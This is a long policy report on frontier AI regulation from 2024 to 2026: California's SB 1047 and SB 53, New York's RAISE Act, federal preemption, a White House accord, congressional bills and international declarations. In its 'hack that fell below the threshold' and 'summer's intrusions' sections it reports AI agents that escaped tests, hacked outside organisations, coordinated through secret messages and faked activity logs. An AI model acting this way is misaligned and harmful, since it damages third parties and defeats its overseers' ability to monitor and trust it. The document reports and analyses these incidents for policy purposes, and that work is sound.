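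California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so its legislature has more direct authority over frontier developers than any other state's. In 2024 it passed Senate Bill 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. Before training began, developers would have needed the ability to shut the model down completely. If a developer broke these rules and somebody was hurt, the attorney general could have sued for penalties based on the cost of the training compute.

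Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose the bill, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use models.

Newsom then appointed a group of experts, who recommended an approach called "trust but verify". In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, along those lines (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). According to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), technology companies lobbied against the bill and weakened it further. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

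| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act, New York (signed 2025, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required | Not required |
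| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 has the same compute threshold as the bill Newsom vetoed, so his complaint about large models applies to both. But a poorly chosen threshold does less harm when a law mostly requires companies to publish information. SB 53's heaviest duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For the smallest of these developers, a $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent.

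These developers must say how they deal with catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. SB 53 does not set a minimum standard for how they do this, and an analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". But once developers publish their framework, they must follow it. This makes a company's promises legally binding, which a voluntary accord cannot do, though the company still chooses what to promise.

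A less noticed duty that may prove the most useful requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers may use their strongest models for months before releasing them, and customers and outside researchers cannot see how the models are used during that time. The public cannot see the summaries. It also cannot request incident reports, which the state may share with the legislature and the governor, sometimes after removing sensitive details, according to CalMatters (2025).

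### New York follows, and strengthens little

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The RAISE Act's original text was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

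Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed its ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, cut the penalties and copied much of the rest from California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents and set up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been enforced.

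Illinois has since enacted a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Because the laws are similar, developers can prepare much the same documents for each state, but a gap in California's law is likely to reappear in the others.

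### The fight over preemption

Many AI companies and their allies in Washington do not want states to have such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies and slow the country in its competition with China, and that state laws would let California's legislature set policy for people who had never voted for it. Opponents, including governors and attorneys general from both parties, objected that Congress would override state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

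The Senate removed the measure on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise between the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had collapsed the day before, and Cruz, the measure's main sponsor, joined the majority once it had no chance of passing. The vote was still a serious defeat for the industry, and a second attempt later that year, through the annual defence bill, also failed.

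President Trump then sought part of the same result without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws. The order exempted several subjects, including child safety.

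An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. To overturn SB 53, the federal government would have to persuade a court that it conflicts with a federal law or with the Constitution. There is no general federal law on frontier AI. The government could argue that California is unlawfully regulating business in other states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from outside the state. Companies may have a better argument in the right to free speech, which limits what a government can force anyone to publish. Musk's xAI made this argument in a December 2025 lawsuit against another California law, which requires developers to describe their training data.

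The order did not stop the states. New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act later the same month, Illinois passed its law, and California's SB 53 remained in force. The threat may have made legislators more cautious about requiring more than disclosure, but Hochul had her own reasons to match California, so it is hard to tell how much effect the threat had.

SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's if they are at least as strict. The act also preempts local law by forbidding cities and counties to adopt their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A Californian city therefore could not regulate that risk the way Cambridge regulated recombinant DNA, by passing its own ordinance, in 1977. Congress was considering several bills on frontier AI in late 2026,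 and one of the main issues is whether they will override state laws.

### The hack that fell below the threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, which pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision, had broken out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mission Local, the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 found a board where they could leave one another secret messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing.

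California had passed SB 53 to learn about incidents like these. But at a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

This follows from the definition in SB 53, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, and the hack did far less than $1 billion of damage. The incident could still count if a model deceived its developer in a way that made catastrophe materially more likely, outside a test designed to provoke deception. That seems at least arguable, because METR, the testing organisation, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and the test was meant to measure hacking skill. Even so, developers will not reliably report incidents if the duty to do so depends on such a fine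 reading of the law.

SB 53 mostly leaves out near misses, which are often the best evidence available before a disaster. This omission defeats much of the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, which SB 53 was supposed to ease by producing evidence for later laws.

Public information about the hack came from OpenAI and the investigators it let in. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

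Wiener, who was running for Congress when he made the claim, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, since the bill counted a model acting on its own as a reportable incident if this increased the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody died. Its auditors could also have asked the questions that METR had to leave out, although the first yearly audits would only just have begun. The shutdown duty would probably have made less difference. The agents were running on OpenAI's own systems, so the company could presumably have stopped them once it understood what they were doing, and a shutdown switch is of little use before then.

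California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement refers to incidents involving OpenAI and its models, and to compliance with California's laws in general. A subpoena can compel OpenAI to hand over documents, so the state may learn more through its ordinary investigative powers than through its AI reporting system.

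### Europe's first enforcement test

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post, Gao reports. The AI Office's power to fine companies took effect less than two weeks after the disclosure. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

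*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered some documents about the hacks, but that the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Among other things, the office asked whether they ran their models in environments that the models could not escape. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

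By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that might open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it had only sent them questions and was still assessing their replies. It had not fined either company or ordered any model off the market over the hacks.

The AI Act itself may be the largest obstacle, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase appears to mean planned trials outside a laboratory, and these agents got out by accident. According to Stanciuc, the Commission might reply that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

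If the companies win this argument, the EU's strongest powers over a model will apply only after its release, by which time a model with hacking skills may already have done harm during training or testing. Britain did the opposite with embryos and required a licence for the research itself. The EU's exemption was sensibly meant to spare scientists from regulation while their work stayed in the laboratory, but it fits badly when experiments can reach the internet.

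### What companies have changed

Safety frameworks are the most visible apparent effect of these laws, but they are among the hardest to attribute to them. Anthropic published one for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published voluntary frameworks by the middle of 2024. The main change the laws have made so far is that California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. The practical effect of this power is uncertain. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

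From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incident reports with the companies' names removed, which should make the number of reports easier to judge. Few reports could mean that there were few serious incidents or that the reporting threshold is too high, and after the Hugging Face case the second explanation will be hard to dismiss.

There is little evidence that the rules on frontier models have delayed releases. The best-known delays in Europe came in 2024, before those rules applied. Apple held back AI features because of the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and Meta withheld a model that could process images, which it blamed on an unpredictable regulatory environment. These cases show that a company will keep a product out of Europe over legal risk, but not whether the AI Act has made any model safer.

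The summer's incidents have had their clearest effect on California policy. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. He also signed two laws that prepare for outside checks, one on independent organisations that verify AI systems and one on a public register of AI auditors. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53.

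The plans that followed in November go beyond the bill Newsom vetoed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state, rather than the companies, should set minimum standards, and that independent testers should examine models both during training and before release. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help. These are recommendations, and most would need new legislation. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the legislature and the next governor will decide.

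## The 2026 White House accord and the bills to replace it

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, so the federal government relied on the developers' consent. An executive order in June invited them to show officials their strongest models before release. On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on safety checks. Three bills in Congress would replace these arrangements with binding rules.

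### An invitation to share models

The White House issued the June order because AI models were getting better at hacking. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that criminals with such models could exploit software flaws far faster than defenders can fix them. An earlier version of the order would reportedly have asked developers to share models up to 90 days before release. The White House withdrew it on 21 May, after Trump reportedly objected that it would handicap American companies against Chinese ones.

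The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut this to 30 days. It told federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs electronic intelligence, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", a small group of early users that the government helps choose.

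The order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence, and it sets no penalty for staying out. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that stays out might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. They also see some continuity with 2023, when the Biden White House persuaded leading developers to promise safety tests before release.

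The scheme has two large gaps. It covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. And the 30 days are counted back from a model's release, although developers run their models internally well before that.

### The summer's intrusions

The second gap soon mattered. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its own models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal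 this. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar intrusions by their models.

All of these happened during the companies' own tests, which the June order does not regulate. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The largest developers would have to report incidents, preserve the records and be able to shut their systems down. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust agents that somebody can stop.

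### Executives who want to slow down

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been one of the most outspoken advocates of a slowdown.

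Companies have reason to ask a government for this, since a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States is competing with China, the same worry that had delayed the June order. That is a good objection to a halt by the United States alone, but a weaker reply to the July statement, which asked for an international effort and the tools to make one possible.

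### Stalled talks in the Senate

For a few weeks in September, a law seemed close. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

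The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others in opposing that last provision in a letter to the Senate on 16 September (ARI, 2026). They wanted federal standards to be a minimum that states could exceed, and asked for government-set safety rules and compulsory independent audits.

The talks had stopped by 29 September. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat negotiating with him, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the committee would not act before the November elections. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

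### What the companies promised

Trump announced the accord later on the day that the Senate standstill became public. The signatories besides Trump were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. Each company promised to:

- put "robust internal controls" on its AI systems;
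- have an internal team monitor their safety;
- hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work;
- set up a committee of its board to review the reports from inside and outside.

The companies also said they would work to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). The text adds that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" into law.

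The accord contains no penalties. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police one another, because their businesses would suffer if something went wrong. That incentive is incomplete because, although a company does suffer when its model causes a scandal, much of the harm falls on other people, such as the owners of the hacked systems.

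The list of signatories suggests that the accord requires little. Meta signed it after refusing to sign the European Union's stricter code of practice. Amazon and Microsoft signed the European code but not the accord.

Opponents in Congress also blocked a bill that day that would have provided 45 days of access to models before release. The June order set a maximum of 30 days.

### Deadlines without a finishing date

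The accord originally had no timetable. In early December the companies agreed one with the administration's AI task force, which Trump's officials call the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for these controls, and will "aim" to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

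These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises, such as hiring an auditor by December 31. But the companies have not agreed when the auditors must finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline even if no outsider had finished assessing any of its models.

### Whether promises are enough

Speed is the best argument for the accord. The companies signed it about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, while the Senate could not agree on a bill to introduce. Promises are also easier to revise than statutes. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026) that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research.

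A voluntary scheme can also prepare the way for a law, as Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority did for embryo research. If the auditors hired under the accord develop good methods, Congress could later make those methods compulsory.

But British scientists had a strong reason to make their scheme work, because the House of Commons had recently backed a near-ban on their research. The AI companies, by contrast, signed when the threat of legislation was unusually weak. The task force's deadlines came in the same week as two strict new bills, which may have encouraged the companies to accept firmer dates, though the timing alone cannot show this.

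Critics object that the companies are judging themselves. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before. According to The Straits Times, the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This is a useful check for systems that misbehave, but it doesn't test whether the designers' intentions were acceptable. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, stressed that the leading companies' intentions need to match the public interest. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

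The arguments for speed and against self-policing are compatible, because a government could accept the promises now and also pass a law. The accord does harm only if Congress decides because of it that a law is unnecessary, which does not seem to have happened so far.

### The Trade Commission's existing powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did not need a new law to investigate AI companies, because it can already act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies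 had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

This power could give the accord a little legal force. The FTC has long treated a broken public promise, such as a false privacy policy, as deception, and the accord is a public promise. The FTC might therefore act against a company that announced an outside audit and never arranged one. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". The FTC also usually acts after the event and on behalf of consumers, so its powers are poorly suited to deciding whether a dangerous model should be released.

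### A licence in practice

The administration may already be making such decisions. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, likewise calls the review that grew out of the June order a "de facto" licensing system. Both descriptions imply that developers share a model with the government and wait for its agreement, although no law requires them to.

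The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the review. In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the agencies had nearly finished, but that it was still unclear which models would qualify and whether taking part was truly voluntary. By mid-October the government had not published the framework. According to Conner, outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a developer in the scheme could also share its models with foreign governments. The question of foreign sharing matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests models before release under its own voluntary arrangements.

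Unofficial licensing can stop a dangerous model without waiting for Congress, but it lacks the safeguards of an official system, such as Britain's licensing of embryo research. The American test is classified, and the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. It would be hard for a developer to show that officials had broken a rule by delaying its release, or for the public to show that they had been too lenient.

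It is also unclear who directs the testers. The federal centre that evaluates AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department and is meant to be independent. (Trump has told agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence"; the bills in Congress still call the centre CAISI.) But in November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

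If the White House can influence the tests, it could go easy on a friendly company or hold up a critic. The companies have ties to the president. The Straits Times reported that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This doesn't show that anyone has altered a test result, but with secret criteria even an honest centre would struggle to prove that nobody had.

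### Three bills compared

Three bills would create a more formal system. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a full draft on 2 December. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The FRONTIER Act is older, and its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has recently revised it.

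All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison below follows Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
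| Condition for release | The model meets safety standards set by the government | The government approves the model | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The government, if the model is dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

MONITOR is the closest to British embryo licensing, because a developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. Under FRONTIER, the government would have to step in to stop a release, so a regulator that was short of staff or unsure of its evidence might let one go ahead.

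SAFE would apply earlier in development, requiring models to be tested before a company uses them internally as well as before release. It therefore comes closest to covering the kind of accident that happened in the summer. It would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties. If that had been law in July, Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim against OpenAI.

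SAFE is also the first of these bills to address the speed of development. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into building them. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which is close to what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the tools to control. The bill would give this considerable power to an agency whose independence is already in doubt.

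Private testers would be less exposed to White House pressure, but if developers choose and pay them, a tester that fails too many models may lose customers. The choice between SAFE and the other two bills therefore depends partly on whether one worries more about political or commercial pressure.

### How the bills became stricter

The FRONTIER Act's approach to state laws changed over six months. In June Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. By July they had limited the override to three specific functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The December version leaves stronger state laws alone, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Some supporters of the July bill had wanted a single national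 standard, so the change may have lost the bill votes.

The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), used California's measure of catastrophe and applied some duties to any developer above California's compute threshold. It required published safety frameworks and yearly independent audits only from developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Counting spending was a sensible addition, since a company with rich investors and few customers can build a powerful model while staying below California's $500 million revenue threshold.

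The companies have also tried to shape the law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. The bill is in tension with Amodei's calls for a slowdown, although a company can sincerely want its rivals to slow down and still prefer a law that doesn't restrict its own releases.

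### The problem of time

Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect only 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost at once. A new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but at the rate METR measured, AI time horizons would become 32 times as long in those 18 months. The evaluators would start work on models very different from those the bill was written for. The emergency power is important because it would be most of the law in force during that period.

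Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead propose a bill for a pause. A moratorium would give Congress and regulators time to catch up, but it would also need a rule for when to end, which is harder to write for frontier AI than it was for recombinant DNA. An American pause would not bind Chinese developers, so Trump's objection applies more strongly to this bill than to the other three.

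None of the bills is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Democrats will control the next one, so the sponsors should find it easier to get hearings and votes when they reintroduce their bills. But Trump could veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. The three bills have only one Republican sponsor among them, on SAFE.

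## International bodies and proposed treaties on AI

Neither Congress nor China's government can forbid the other country's companies to train an AI model, but a treaty could bind both countries. In December 2026, no treaty limited how powerful an AI model anyone could build, although governments had created a scientific panel, signed several declarations and negotiated one convention on AI and human rights.

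### Summits and a scientific panel

The summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. The meeting also led to a scientific report on the risks, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks of the kind California has since made compulsory. Later summits focused more on investment and economic development. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, and development was the main priority at the 2026 summit in New Delhi.

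The UN General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise research in a yearly report. They may not tell governments what to do, and their remit excludes military AI. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing them. The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting open to every government.

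The Dialogue first met in July 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. In November the panel published a brief on helping countries to test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many of those languages. The brief is useful, but evidence matters most when somebody has the power to act on it. The ozone treaty's expert panels reported to governments that could vote to tighten the treaty's limits, whereas the UN panel reports to the Dialogue, which has no limits on AI to tighten.

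### Three declarations in nine weeks

After the summer's intrusions by AI agents, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds. The appeal does not commit anyone to creating this institution, but one with a role in verification would go beyond what the summits had produced.

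The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two weeks later President Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The developers promised to be able to shut down their models "including during training and internal use". The summer's hacks happened during training or internal use, which the EU's AI Act largely exempts. But the developers accepted outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help.

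*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks a means of enforcement. Macron has since suggested enforcing it by requiring companies to accept its principles to gain access to markets, which would resemble the trade bans in the ozone treaty. Google and Meta, which were not among the original signatories, earn too much in Europe to ignore such a condition, but Macron would first have to turn it into law.

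The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common testing methods, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford to implement them. The summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urged governments and investors to spend more on AI in poorer countries.

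Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue the idea. A year is very little time for diplomats, who spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol for biological weapons without success. Meanwhile, at the rate METR measured in 2026, models' time horizons would grow about tenfold before the deadline.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made a more modest demand: governments should have a "kill switch" that cuts off their country's access to a model in an emergency, as a condition of sale. A small country could write this condition into a contract or a national law without waiting for a treaty, although the company might decline to sell there. A kill switch also would not stop an agent attacking from abroad. Mottley agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, but collecting the money would probably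 require a foreign court's help.

### A convention with legal force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the risks and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

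These duties are binding but have little to do with how developers build frontier AI. Each country can decide how to apply the convention to private companies, national defence is exempt, and the convention gives nobody the power to inspect a laboratory or impose a fine. It might help someone whom an algorithm had wrongly refused a benefit, but it would not stop a dangerous training run. The United States signed it under President Biden, but a signature without ratification does not bind a country.

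### What the United States and China will accept

On 23 September Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. Bengio called for licensing frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and fast reporting of incidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported the exchange, along with a British promise to make AI control central to the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

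At the same meeting China called for shared global governance, as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) noted. Its premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. China's position sounds more favourable to a treaty, but it commits China to little while the United States refuses to negotiate one. China has not yet had to choose between a treaty and keeping inspectors out of its data centres. Neither country's leader signed the September appeal or appeared on the original list for the Paris Call.

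The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk directly. At a summit in Washington in late September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese state news agency Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had started, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

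An incident channel is a sensible first step because it requires little trust. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick call could persuade China that the attack was an accident. Deeper cooperation is harder. Hatz reviews a study by Ding of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. When the technology was complex, sharing it required engineers to work closely together, and each side risked exposing secrets.

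### An inspection agency for AI

In 2023 Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an agency like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. The agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect the systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their use.

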